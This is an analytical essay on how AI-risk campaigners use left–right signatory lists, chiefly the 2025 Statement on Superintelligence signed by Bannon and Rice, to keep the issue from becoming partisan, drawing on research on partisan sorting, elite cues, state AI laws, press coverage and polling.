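# Left–right coalitions and signatory lists as a way to keep AI risk from becoming a party issue

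## What is the strategy meant to prevent?

In October 2025 Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a one-sentence call to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. CyberScoop noted that Bannon had been Donald Trump's chief strategist in the White House and Rice had been Barack Obama's national security adviser. The statement came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned on the dangers of AI for more than a decade.

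Some campaigners on AI risk deliberately recruit well-known people from the left and the right to back the same demand, hoping to keep the issue from becoming identified with one party. A *cross-ideological coalition* is a group of people or organisations with opposed general politics who publicly back one demand on one issue. Such a coalition usually uses a *signatory list*, the names published under an open letter or statement. Organisers choose these names partly for what the mix conveys.

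Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and many leading AI companies say they intend to build it. Writing for the institute in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) says experts warn that nobody knows how to control such a system, and that the harms could range from mass economic displacement to human extinction. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same respondents were split on whether the country should slow down and risk falling behind others, and Trump's voters in particular wanted to keep the lead over China. A large majority can therefore agree about the danger while the parties increasingly disagree about what to do.

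### Support and sorting

*Partisan sorting* is the process of opinion on an issue lining up with party membership. The *partisan gap* is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who hold a view, and it measures how far sorting has gone. Neither measures how popular the view is. Suppose a country has 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, and a pollster asks them at different times whether they favour a ban on superintelligence.

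| | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | National support | Partisan gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Popular, unsorted | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Popular, partly sorted | 70% | 50% | 60% | 20 points |
| Popular, sorted | 80% | 40% | 60% | 40 points |
| Unpopular, unsorted | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

A pollster who published only the national figure would report no change across the first three rows. Yet by the third row most Republicans oppose the ban. The last row shows the reverse: a cause can lose its majority without becoming a party issue at all. (Adding a block of independents who stay at 60% leaves the first three national figures where they are.)

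The first row could become the third in two ways. Twenty Democrats might start to support the ban while twenty Republicans turn against it. Or twenty Republicans who favour the ban might switch parties with twenty Democrats who oppose it, which would open the gap to 40 points without anyone changing their mind about AI. The political scientist Morris Fiorina reviews the American evidence in *The Political Parties Have Sorted*. He writes that people more often change their opinions to fit their party than change party to fit their opinions, though he cites a study of abortion that found the opposite.

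Abortion is also his best real example of the parties moving apart while national opinion stays flat. Since the 1970s the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, has asked Americans whether abortion should be legal in each of six circumstances, such as rape or low income. The average respondent said yes to about four of the six, and that average barely moved in roughly forty years. Democrats and Republicans began to separate after 1992 and ended up at about 4.5 and 3.5 circumstances. That gap is much smaller than the one between the party platforms, which were close to opposite ends of the scale, but it grew while the national average barely changed, as in the invented table.

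Sorting differs from *affective polarization*, which is dislike and distrust of the other party's supporters rather than disagreement about policy. Druckman, Green and Iyengar (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?*, treat its rise as a notable development in American politics this century. Two people can hold the same view of AI and still detest each other's parties. But sorting and affective polarization may reinforce each other. Fiorina imagines a Republican family in 1964 whose son announces his engagement to a Democrat. The family would have asked what kind of Democrat, since the party then included both union loyalists and Southern conservatives. When parties are better sorted, the label alone seems enough, and the family fills in the rest from stereotype.

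### Cues and endorsements

Campaigners care about names because people use the known positions of politicians and other prominent figures, called *elite cues*, as a guide to their own. Few voters will read a proposal to prohibit superintelligence, but many will notice who supports it. But in two experiments, Bullock (2011), in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, found that information about a policy moved people's attitudes at least as much as cues from party leaders did. He added that people rarely have even a modest amount of such information. Most presumably have even less on a subject as new and technical as this one, and so rely more on cues.

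A *bipartisan endorsement* is support for a policy from all or some members of both parties. *AI Safety Newsletter 65* ran its item on the superintelligence letter under the words "Bipartisan Coalition". The newsletter comes from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that organised a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The label is fair in that the signatories include major figures of the left and the right, but their signatures don't show that either party, as an organisation, had taken up the letter's demand.

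A *counter-partisan endorsement* comes from someone whose party or ideology would lead people to expect opposition, so whether a name counts depends on what the audience expected. The White House was scornful of this kind of worry at the time of the letter. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology policy director, had recently dismissed the "existential risk" of AI. A Republican who took the administration as a guide would have been surprised to find Bannon on the list, while Rice's name was probably less of a surprise to Democrats. A list can therefore be bipartisan as a whole but contain a counter-partisan endorsement only for readers from one party. Bannon's signature would have been counter-partisan even if no Democrat had signed.

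### Four aims that are easy to run together

The institute says its statement is meant to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. It does not mention parties in that description, although Hardin advertises a "politically diverse coalition". A mixed list can serve at least four purposes, and evidence that it serves one is often poor evidence that it serves the others.

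The most ambitious aim is to keep public opinion from dividing along party lines. The relevant measure is the partisan gap over time. A small gap after a list is launched proves little by itself, since the gap may have been small beforehand. Ideally, one would compare it with how large the gap would have grown without the list.

Experiments give reason to doubt that a mixed coalition will also reduce hostility between partisans, as some people hope. In *Reducing Affective Polarization*, Huddy and Yair (2021) gave 937 people, across two studies, a mock news story in which party leaders were either warm or hostile to each other and, separately, either reached a compromise on immigration or failed to. Warm relations reduced dislike of the other party, but compromise on the policy did not. A signatory list is more like the compromise than the warmth, because Bannon and Rice could sign the same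 text without ever being in a room together. A joint appearance on a stage might reduce hostility more, even if it changed nobody's opinion about AI.

A narrower aim is to give lawmakers political cover. A Republican who votes to restrain AI companies may be accused of helping the Democrats, and can respond by pointing to Bannon. For this to work, a few hundred legislators, their staff and the people who might attack them have to know about the list, but most voters don't. Votes that cross party lines would be evidence that it is working. Legislators can cast such votes even while the gap between the parties widens in the polls, and they can divide by party on something that voters of both parties agree on.

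The odd mixture of names also helped the list get press attention. Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) led with Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Other outlets emphasized how unlikely the combination was. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* is the clearest example, and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) ran pictures of the prince, the rapper will.i.am and Bannon. Rice appears in none of those headlines or pictures. Someone who only skimmed the coverage would have learned that a famous right-winger wanted a ban, but could easily have missed that a prominent Democrat did too. The publicity therefore partly obscured the left–right balance that was supposed to convey the message.

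### Why campaigners fear a party issue

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on LessWrong, an online forum where many people who work on AI risk write, argues that "a polarized issue is a stalled issue" and uses climate change as its warning example. It describes bipartisanship as unstable, because opponents with money at stake will try to push an issue into one party's camp and only continuous effort keeps it out. The essay argues that general appeals to survival will not be enough, since the appeal to save the planet was also general and did not keep climate change from becoming polarized. It therefore recommends that safety organisations stay formally nonpartisan, that their public figures keep quiet about unrelated causes, and that the movement cultivate champions on both the left and the right.

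Another argument for broad alliances does not depend on parties. *Keep the Coalition Large*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asks supporters not to bundle superintelligence with AI art, drone warfare or anything else, since every added condition drives someone away. It cites the Cold War as a precedent, when East and West cooperated to prevent nuclear war while each still regarded the other as a terrible threat. This argument supports making a coalition larger, but ten thousand extra Democrats would do that without improving its balance between parties. AI risk could therefore still become a party issue even if a campaign followed this advice.

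The worry about stalling comes from how American laws pass. The House of Representatives and the Senate must pass the same text, and if the president vetoes it, overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, so a bare majority is usually not enough. All House seats and about a third of Senate seats are up for election every two years, so control of Congress can change while the president stays in office.

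Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections, as Miller (2026) reported in *Balance of power latest*, while Trump remains president. A partial count in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) gave them 220 House seats and 53 in the Senate, including two independents. If all of those members backed a bill on superintelligence, its sponsors would still need seven Republican senators to end debate, and 14 Republican senators and 70 Republican representatives to override a veto. Final tallies may shift these numbers a little, but not enough for either party to legislate alone.

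Congress was already deadlocked on AI regulation before the election. In September 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described consensus on federal regulation as "almost unimaginable this year", and *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) found little agreement among lawmakers on what to do. Partisan sorting is not necessarily the cause, since legislators can also fail to agree because the question is hard, because companies lobby them, or because members of the same party want different things.

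Campaigners also fear reversal. A party that cannot pass a law can act through the executive branch, but the next president can undo that in a day. Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025. International policy has shifted too. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone contrasts Britain's "AI Safety Summit" of November 2023 with the Paris "AI Action Summit" of early 2025, where vice president JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. She lists changes of government as one possible cause, alongside competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition over AI, so the episode only partly supports the campaigners' theory. The theory also applies less fully to parliamentary systems, where a government with a secure majority can usually legislate over the opposition's objections. This weakens the fear of stalling but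 not the fear of reversal.

Not everyone in the movement accepts that partisanship is the danger. The forum writer garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, argues that a politician who embraces a popular issue benefits without harming the issue. As evidence, he says that Trump faced intensely partisan criticism over tariffs and what garrison calls the occupation of Minneapolis, and retreated on both because they were unpopular. He wants money to go to partisan groups with large audiences, including those on the right.

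The third row of the table shows where this disagreement matters. American parties choose their candidates in primary elections, where most voters are the party's own supporters. A Republican member of Congress who backs the ban in that row agrees with 60% of the country but with 40% of the people who decide whether that member can run again. National popularity may well influence a president, as garrison says, but it is much less clear that it influences a legislator in a safe seat. His examples concern policies that were already unpopular, so they are weak evidence of what happens to Republican opinion once Democrats campaign on an issue for years. Democrats may soon test this. Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, reported just before the midterms that the party was turning anxiety about AI into a rallying cry for the next presidential race.

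## How does a new issue become a party issue?

American politicians divided by party over racial desegregation several years before their voters did. Carmines and Stimson (1986), in *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, used this case to explain how an issue can come to define the parties, a process they called *issue evolution*. In 1945, when their data begin, Republicans in Congress were more liberal on race than Democrats, whose leadership was still strongly Southern, but by 1980 the Democrats were more liberal.

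The swap began with the 1958 elections, when liberal Democrats replaced many northern Republican senators who had also been liberal on race. The parties' voting records started to shift the next year, but most voters didn't notice. When a 1960 survey asked which party was more likely to see that Black Americans got fair treatment in jobs and housing, about 23% said the Democrats, 21% said the Republicans and 56% saw no difference. The public came to see the Democrats as the more liberal party on race only around 1964. People with strong views on race, who had liked the two parties about equally in 1956 and 1960, then began to prefer one of them. Finally, the racial attitudes of ordinary Democrats and Republicans diverged, as some people switched parties and new voters chose theirs with race in mind.

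Carmines and Stimson tested this order by measuring how well each earlier step predicted yearly changes in the gap between Democratic and Republican voters. Compared with a forecast based only on the gap's own history, Senate votes from four years earlier cut the unexplained variation by 11%, and adding House votes from two years earlier raised the reduction to 34%. Voters' feelings about the parties cut it by 57%. Once those feelings were in the model, the votes in Congress added nothing, as one would expect if politicians influence voters only by changing how voters see and feel about the parties.

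The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest. The opinion data came from only 15 surveys, and the model assumed that voters' perceptions and feelings did not change between election years. Timing alone also can't rule out a common cause. The civil rights movement, for example, could have moved politicians quickly and voters slowly. Carmines and Stimson also picked race because they thought it was the issue most likely to show the process at all. Adams, in *Abortion*, argues that abortion later followed the same path, but most issues never get that far. Carmines and Stimson think voters ignore most of what politicians signal, and that nobody can reliably predict which issue will catch on. Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, find that opinion follows other patterns where the parties don't take opposing positions.

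The partisan gap on race kept growing through the 1970s, when the issue was no longer prominent. If AI followed the same pattern, campaigners would have a much better chance of preventing partisan sorting than of reversing it, and they would do best to act before polls showed a problem.

### Attentive voters, organised groups and presidents

Some voters notice a party split much sooner than others. The political scientist John Zaller explained why with a three-step model. People *receive* a political message if they are paying attention, *accept* it if they trust the source, and later *sample* from what they have accepted when a pollster asks for an opinion. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, it follows that support for a position rises with people's political knowledge when leaders agree on it, but the best-informed people end up furthest apart when leaders disagree.

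*The mainstream and polarization effects* (Zaller 1992) gives an example of cross-party agreement. In 1971 Richard Nixon, a Republican president, unexpectedly imposed wage and price controls, and commentators across the political spectrum approved. Support for controls among Republican activists jumped from 37% to 82% within days. Support among Democratic activists barely changed, because most already favoured controls, and support among the general public rose by about 10 points. Nixon had closed most of a partisan gap by adopting the other party's position. However, signatories of an open letter lack a president's authority, and Nixon's critics did not spend the following weeks telling Republicans that he was wrong.

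When leaders disagree, well-informed voters tend to divide along party lines. In a 2008 survey that Zaller (2012) analysed in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, partisan differences on taxes, abortion, the Iraq war and handguns were widest among the best-informed voters. Among these voters, 73% of those who did not support higher taxes on the rich wanted to limit abortion, compared with 16% of those who supported them. A position on tax rates doesn't imply one on abortion, and Zaller thinks many people had simply taken both from leaders they trusted, although he concedes that a single survey can't prove it.

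His earlier account gave experts the leading role in starting this process, but he now gives it to "policy demanders", meaning interest groups and activists who care intensely about certain issues and work together to get sympathetic candidates nominated. A politician who owes a nomination to such groups can't easily abandon their positions, even when most voters would welcome it. This is how a position that a few politicians took for their own reasons can become the party line. A signatory list does little to prevent this unless the groups that influence nominations also sign, or at least stay neutral.

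Zaller's revised account is also less pessimistic about voters. He cites Gabriel Lenz's finding that people often adopt their party leader's opinion but give it little weight when they vote. He adds that some fears and resentments, such as fear of communism and hatred of taxes, are hard for leaders to shape, so politicians follow them instead. If fear of AI proved similar, leaders of both parties might have to adapt to it.

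Presidents can divide Congress even on issues with little left–right content. In *Dividers, Not Uniters* (2008), a study of Senate votes from 1981 to 2004, the political scientist Frances Lee found that senators split along party lines more often when an issue was on the president's agenda, even if it had no obvious connection to the usual ideological disputes. Lee argues that a president's success helps one party at the next election and hurts the other, so each has a reason to fight over it regardless of the policy's content. The same could happen to a president's proposal on AI, even if voters agreed about it.

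### Four triggers in the state legislatures

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines AI in state politics. It draws on a survey of state legislators from late 2021 and early 2022, and traces how three states passed AI laws between 2019 and 2022. It looks for four things that can set off a partisan fight: how legislators define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part, and which existing policy area, or *policy subsystem*, the bill falls into. Criminal justice, for example, is a subsystem with its own lobbies, preferred solutions and long-running disputes.

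| Law | Main problem debated | What it did | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idaho, 2019: risk scores for defendants awaiting trial | Racial bias at first, then transparency | Opened the tools' documents to the public | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019: AI analysis of video job interviews | Privacy and transparency | Required notice and consent | Bipartisan |
| Illinois, 2021: amendment to the 2019 law | Racial bias | Required some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity | Some Republicans opposed |
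| Colorado, 2021: insurance pricing | Discrimination | Required insurers to test their systems and report | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition | Several, including discrimination | Paused new purchases by police and schools, and set interim rules | Republicans divided |

The survey went to 7,355 legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states replied, a response rate of under 2%. Only about 43 of the respondents were Democrats, so the percentages are rough, but 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans agreed that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. Legislators tended to disagree once they got specific about race. Idaho's bill originally required proof that the risk-scoring tools were free of bias, and some legislators denied that any bias existed. The Republican sponsor then argued that people at least needed to see inside the "black box". The legislature dropped the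 bias requirement and passed the rest of the bill with no votes against.

Policy tools divided the respondents more sharply. Among Democrats, 67% supported formal government regulation, but only 38% of Republicans did, and most Republicans preferred lighter oversight. In Illinois, Republicans were comfortable with companies telling job applicants that they used AI. Two years later, some of them balked at making companies report data, even though the new rule had no enforcement provisions.

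Republican legislators also gave far more weight to private companies' views than Democrats did. This usually favours the opponents of regulation, as in Colorado in 2021, when insurers and chambers of commerce opposed civil rights and consumer groups. But in Idaho, the companies that insure bail bonds wanted the law, and their trade association helped to draft it. Risk scores threaten their business by helping courts release defendants without bail. Academics could also reach both parties. Six gave evidence on Colorado's facial recognition bill, all in favour, while only two witnesses opposed it.

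The policy area, or subsystem, that an AI bill fell under mattered because legislators brought their existing loyalties to it. On police use of AI, 51% of Democrats but only 18% of Republicans thought that the risks outweighed the benefits. On self-driving cars, 28% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans thought so. Sponsors could use such differences by placing a bill in whichever area suited them, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, so the fight over it was not only about policing.

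It is hard to say which trigger was responsible for the outcome in any of these cases. Colorado's two bills differed in the problem, the witnesses and the policy area, and one restrained businesses while the other mostly restrained government. The facial recognition bill was also strict, which on this theory should have united Republicans against it. The study covered only bills that became law, so it would miss any trigger strong enough to kill a bill.

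They give several reasons why the early openings narrowed. Sponsors increasingly tied AI to subjects on which the parties already had fixed positions. AI developers' scattered lobbying became better organised. Unknown risks began to feel concrete, which left less room for deferring to experts. Above all, some of the early agreement may have been what they call "pseudo-consensus". Democrats accepted weak rules as a first step, while Republicans may have accepted them to head off stronger ones. Such an agreement would last only until someone proposed stronger rules.

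However, their data end in 2022, and only the Illinois case shows an opening narrow over time. Surveys of local officials from around the same period point partly the other way. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that support for regulating AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats between 2022 and 2023, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The partisan gap halved, from 32 points to 16, just as ChatGPT was making AI much more prominent, so attention alone evidently doesn't have to divide the parties. In both years, though, the officials disagreed more about policies than about what AI would do, which fits the idea that policy tools are the more dangerous trigger for partisan division.

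### The triggers applied to a ban on superintelligence

Suppose a member of Congress turned the October 2025 statement into a bill that prohibited the development of superintelligence until its conditions were met.

The bill's sponsors would say the problem is that nobody knows how to control such a system. Like Idaho's black box, this problem is new and neither party owns it. The issue would look different if supporters spent the debate on discrimination or help for displaced workers, where the parties have long-standing positions. A mixed list can help, because people who disagree about welfare and race are likely to sign only a statement about a danger they all recognise. But it can't stop a sponsor or an opponent from changing the subject later.

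The choice of policy tool is the part most likely to divide the parties. A ban is about as far from notice and consent as regulation gets, and somebody would have to inspect data centres and punish violators. The Republican legislators in the 2021–22 survey were about 31 points less willing than Democrats to expand government's capacity and expertise in AI. A one-sentence call for a ban doesn't specify which agency would enforce it or with what powers, so people can sign without agreeing on either. Legislators therefore can't learn much from the signatures about whether the coalition would survive a detailed bill.

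A signatory list most directly affects who takes part. It lets a Republican legislator see conservatives among the supporters before hearing from the companies, and scientists' names may have some influence with both parties. The Idaho case suggests that campaigners might gain even more from the support of businesses that expect AI to ruin them, since Republican legislators already tend to listen to business.

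Signatories have little control over which policy area a bill is debated in. Congressional leaders influence which committees take it up, and opponents can try to make it a question of military competition with China. On autonomous weapons, 65% of the Democratic state legislators but only 29% of the Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits, so a debate about defence could divide the parties sharply. Having retired generals or defence officials on the list might make a ban easier to defend in that debate, but it would not move the debate to another policy area.

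### What happens when nobody mentions a party?

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether political arguments about AI would divide people, using a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Each respondent read one of three short political speeches or none, chosen at random. The optimistic speech promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one warned of lost jobs and lower wages, and the balanced one combined the two. Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether they would sign one of three matching petitions on Change.org.

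Among people who read no speech, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The speeches changed those shares as follows.

| Speech | Wanted intervention | Willing to sign any petition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic | down 2.6 points | down 3.0 points |
| Balanced | up 4.0 points | down 3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | up 6.7 points | no clear change |

The speeches mostly weakened people's existing views. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention among initial pessimists, while the pessimistic speech raised worries about jobs mainly among initial optimists. These effects did not differ significantly by political ideology or country. Only about 3% of respondents signed a petition on the website, and just over half of those chose the balanced one. In a follow-up survey of 2,991 respondents about two months later, the speeches no longer had a detectable effect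 on policy preferences.

These results suggest that people do not polarize over AI simply because politicians talk about it. The balanced speech increased demand for policy but made people slightly less willing to sign anything, so campaigners who offer something for everyone may win agreement without prompting much action.

But the researchers' polarization score doesn't measure the gap between the parties. They multiplied the share of people choosing the optimistic petition by the share choosing the pessimistic one, and then by four, so the score is highest when half choose each. It would be zero if nobody chose the optimistic petition, even if everyone who chose the pessimistic one were a Democrat. The score fell after the optimistic and balanced speeches and rose very slightly after the pessimistic one, the closest of the three to what campaigners on AI risk say.

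The experiment is still not a close match for the debate over AI risk. All three speeches are about the economy, and none mentions extinction or loss of control. The speaker is an unnamed, fictitious politician with no party, and no opponent replies. About 84% of respondents saw no political slant in the survey, and the rest were as likely to call it left-wing as right-wing. At the time, party leaders in all three countries rarely mentioned AI or automation in their Facebook posts. The experiment therefore measured how people respond to an argument before the parties have taken sides. A voter who hears the same pessimistic speech from a Democratic presidential candidate also learns where the Democrats stand, and for many Republicans that may matter more than anything in the speech.

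## Who signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence?

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence* with more than 700 signatures. The signers ask for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which would end only once most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and once the public firmly supports doing so. The 30-word demand does not define "broad scientific consensus" or "strong public buy-in", its terms for these two conditions.

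In a short preamble, the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that AI tools may bring health and prosperity, then lists concerns that superintelligence has raised, including economic obsolescence, the loss of civil liberties and dignity, threats to national security, and extinction. This range is useful for a coalition because a union member, a libertarian, a pastor and an admiral could each sign because of a different concern.

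TIME reported that the organisers kept the statement minimal to attract a broad and diverse group of signatories. Little else is public about how they recruited people. In an Associated Press story, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, O'Brien (2025) described the presence of Bannon and Beck as an attempt to appeal to Trump's Make America Great Again movement. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and the institute's president, told O'Brien that he had also written to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers but did not expect them to sign.

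Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, told TIME that people already hold these beliefs but don't feel free to state them. If he is right, each famous signatory makes it a little safer for the next person to sign. That would apply to Republican strategists as much as to AI company employees, one of whom, Leo Gao, signed at launch while working at OpenAI.

The institute claimed more than 15,000 signatures by that evening, and the AI commentator Zvi gave a count of 32,214 soon afterwards in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. By the end of the month, the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* put the total at almost 65,000, slightly below the figure in its title. In July 2026 the statement's own page showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. But the Future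 of Life Institute's catalogue of open letters shows 134,015 for the same statement, and it is unclear why the two figures differ. If the lower one is right, about nine in ten signers joined in the first ten days. Neither total shows how the signers vote, so any judgement about political balance has to rest on the prominent names.

### Which sides are on the list?

| Role | Prominent signers |
| --- | --- |
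| AI scientists | Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao |
| Other scientists and economists | Frank Wilczek, John Mather, Daron Acemoğlu |
| Former US officials | Susan Rice, Jon Wolfsthal, seven former members of Congress |
| Military | Mike Mullen, a retired admiral |
| Politicians abroad | Mary Robinson, former president of Ireland; several British and European parliamentarians |
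| Religious leaders | Johnnie Moore, Walter Kim, Paolo Benanti |
| Business | Steve Wozniak, Richard Branson, Emad Mostaque |
| Political media | Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck |
| Entertainers, writers and royals | Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Stephen Fry, will.i.am, Grimes, Kate Bush, Yuval Noah Harari, Prince Harry and Meghan |

Most of these signatories have no clear place in American party politics. Among those who do, Bannon and Beck have large conservative audiences, and Transformer described Moore, an evangelical leader, as one of Trump's earliest supporters and advisers. Transformer took Moore's signature as further evidence of strong concern on the religious right, but one signature is weak evidence for that. Reuters was more cautious, reading Bannon's support as a sign of "potentially growing" unease among the populist right.

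The best-known Democrats are Rice and Wolfsthal, who both worked on Obama's National Security Council, and Joe Crowley, a former congressman from New York. Admiral Mullen chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under both George W. Bush and Obama, so he doesn't count as a Democrat or a Republican. The institute says the seven former members of Congress who signed come from both parties.

Sitting office-holders are much harder to find among the signers. Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* quotes Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, among them, but one reader replied, "I don't think he actually signed?", apparently about Beyer. Beyer's wording also gives some reason for doubt, since he refers to dangers raised by "these leading thinkers", as an outside supporter might. The names that the institute promoted include no sitting Republican senator, representative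 or governor, and no major Republican donor, business lobby or free-market think tank. Wozniak and Branson are famous businessmen, but conservative business groups don't follow either of them.

The list gives Republican lawmakers limited political cover. A Republican in Congress who wants to support a ban can point to a broadcaster, an evangelical leader and some retired politicians, but none of them has to cast a vote or win the next primary. The list also has few signatories from business, which Republican state legislators tend to heed.

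The left is also thinner than the Bannon–Rice pairing suggests. It consists mainly of Obama-era security officials and liberal entertainers. The institute's launch material promoted no union leader, civil rights organisation or prominent progressive in Congress. So the list joins the populist and religious right to the Democratic foreign-policy establishment, and leaves large parts of both parties out. (The institute later recruited organisations as well as individuals, for a declaration in March 2026 that Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, attributes to conservative, progressive and civil society groups.)

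Bannon's signature shows a split inside Trump's coalition. About a week before the call's launch, David Sacks, then the White House's lead AI adviser, had accused the AI company Anthropic of "fear-mongering", according to Transformer.

### How the list differs from those of 2023

Campaigners had published two well-known open letters on AI in 2023. Neither had drawn its best-known signers from opposite ends of American politics.

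| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | March 2023 | May 2023 | October 2025 |
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety | Future of Life Institute |
| Demand | Stop training AI more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold |
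| Well-known signers | Elon Musk, Wozniak, Bengio, Russell | Hinton, Bengio, Bill Gates, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak, Bannon, Rice, Prince Harry |

The pause letter had more than 1,100 signers within days and eventually over 33,000. It was also much more detailed. Fortune (2023) reported that it called for new regulatory authorities and well-resourced institutions to handle the economic and political disruption. No major company paused, and O'Brien notes that Musk, its most prominent signer, was quietly founding an AI company at the time. Zvi, who welcomed the letter in 2023, now thinks that was a mistake. He says opponents have used it for years to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, assuming they all wanted that particular pause.

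The extinction statement was a single 22-word sentence that proposed no policy. Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explains that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the short text was meant to help. Aguirre's reasoning two years later was similar. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed. Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, near the top. The center advertises these signers as a "historic coalition of experts", whereas the institute advertised political diversity in 2025.

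Zvi places the 2025 statement between the other two, since it demands more than attention but would not stop companies from building ordinary AI. The firmer demand put off the executives, and Altman, Amodei and Musk did not sign. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, Tegmark contrasts the two statements' signers and sees two camps, one that wants to race to superintelligence safely and one that does not want to race at all. The Center for AI Safety called the 2025 signers the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety. That seems right for politics, religion and celebrity, but the 2023 extinction statement had more powerful supporters within the AI industry.

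### What the headlines kept and lost

Journalists were drawn to the unusual mix of signatories. CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban* and The Independent's *Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Will.i.am join unlikely alliance* both emphasized how unlikely the alliance was. The technology site Futurism ran Harrison Dupré's *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon* under the label "Steves Unite". Other headlines paired a celebrity with someone who had technical credentials, as in Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban* and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

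A few headlines led with the scientists or the demand, including The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025) and CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern*.

Together with the stories by O'Brien, Reuters, Transformer, Gizmodo and Semafor, that makes 13 headlines. Six named Prince Harry or Meghan, five named Bannon, and none named Rice or any other Democrat. The only hint in any headline of the conditions for lifting the ban was CBS's "for now".

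This was a partial success for a campaign that wants to avoid looking left-wing, though the prominence of a prince made the story easy to dismiss as celebrity gossip. The host of The World also named Barack Obama among the signers, apparently by mistake, since the institute's own lists include Obama's adviser but not Obama.

The statement reached conservative audiences. The institute mentions coverage on Fox in its newsletter, and Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, reported the demand and both conditions in neutral terms. Turning Point presented Wozniak, Branson, Bengio and Hinton first, so its readers saw the proposal as a warning from technologists before reading about any politics.

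### What did the accompanying poll measure?

The institute released a poll alongside the statement to show that the public agreed with it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports an online survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted from 29 September to 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 points.

Before answering, respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", the poll's term for superintelligence. They read that Meta and OpenAI intended to build it, that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that proponents expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. The answers therefore show what people think after a short briefing, and few would have had a settled opinion beforehand.

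| View of superhuman AI | Share of adults |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody should ever develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 16% |

The top two rows make up the 64% that the institute publicised. Only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible, which is the basis for Tegmark's claim in the launch release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That claim stretches the result, because the 95% includes about 11% who would leave development to normal business, along with everyone who was ambiguous or unsure. The launch release by Hardin also describes the 64% as wanting "scientific agreement" on safety first, but the option in Bryson Gillette's report mentions only confirmation and doesn't specify who would provide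 it. The 30% who want nobody ever to build superintelligence go further than the statement.

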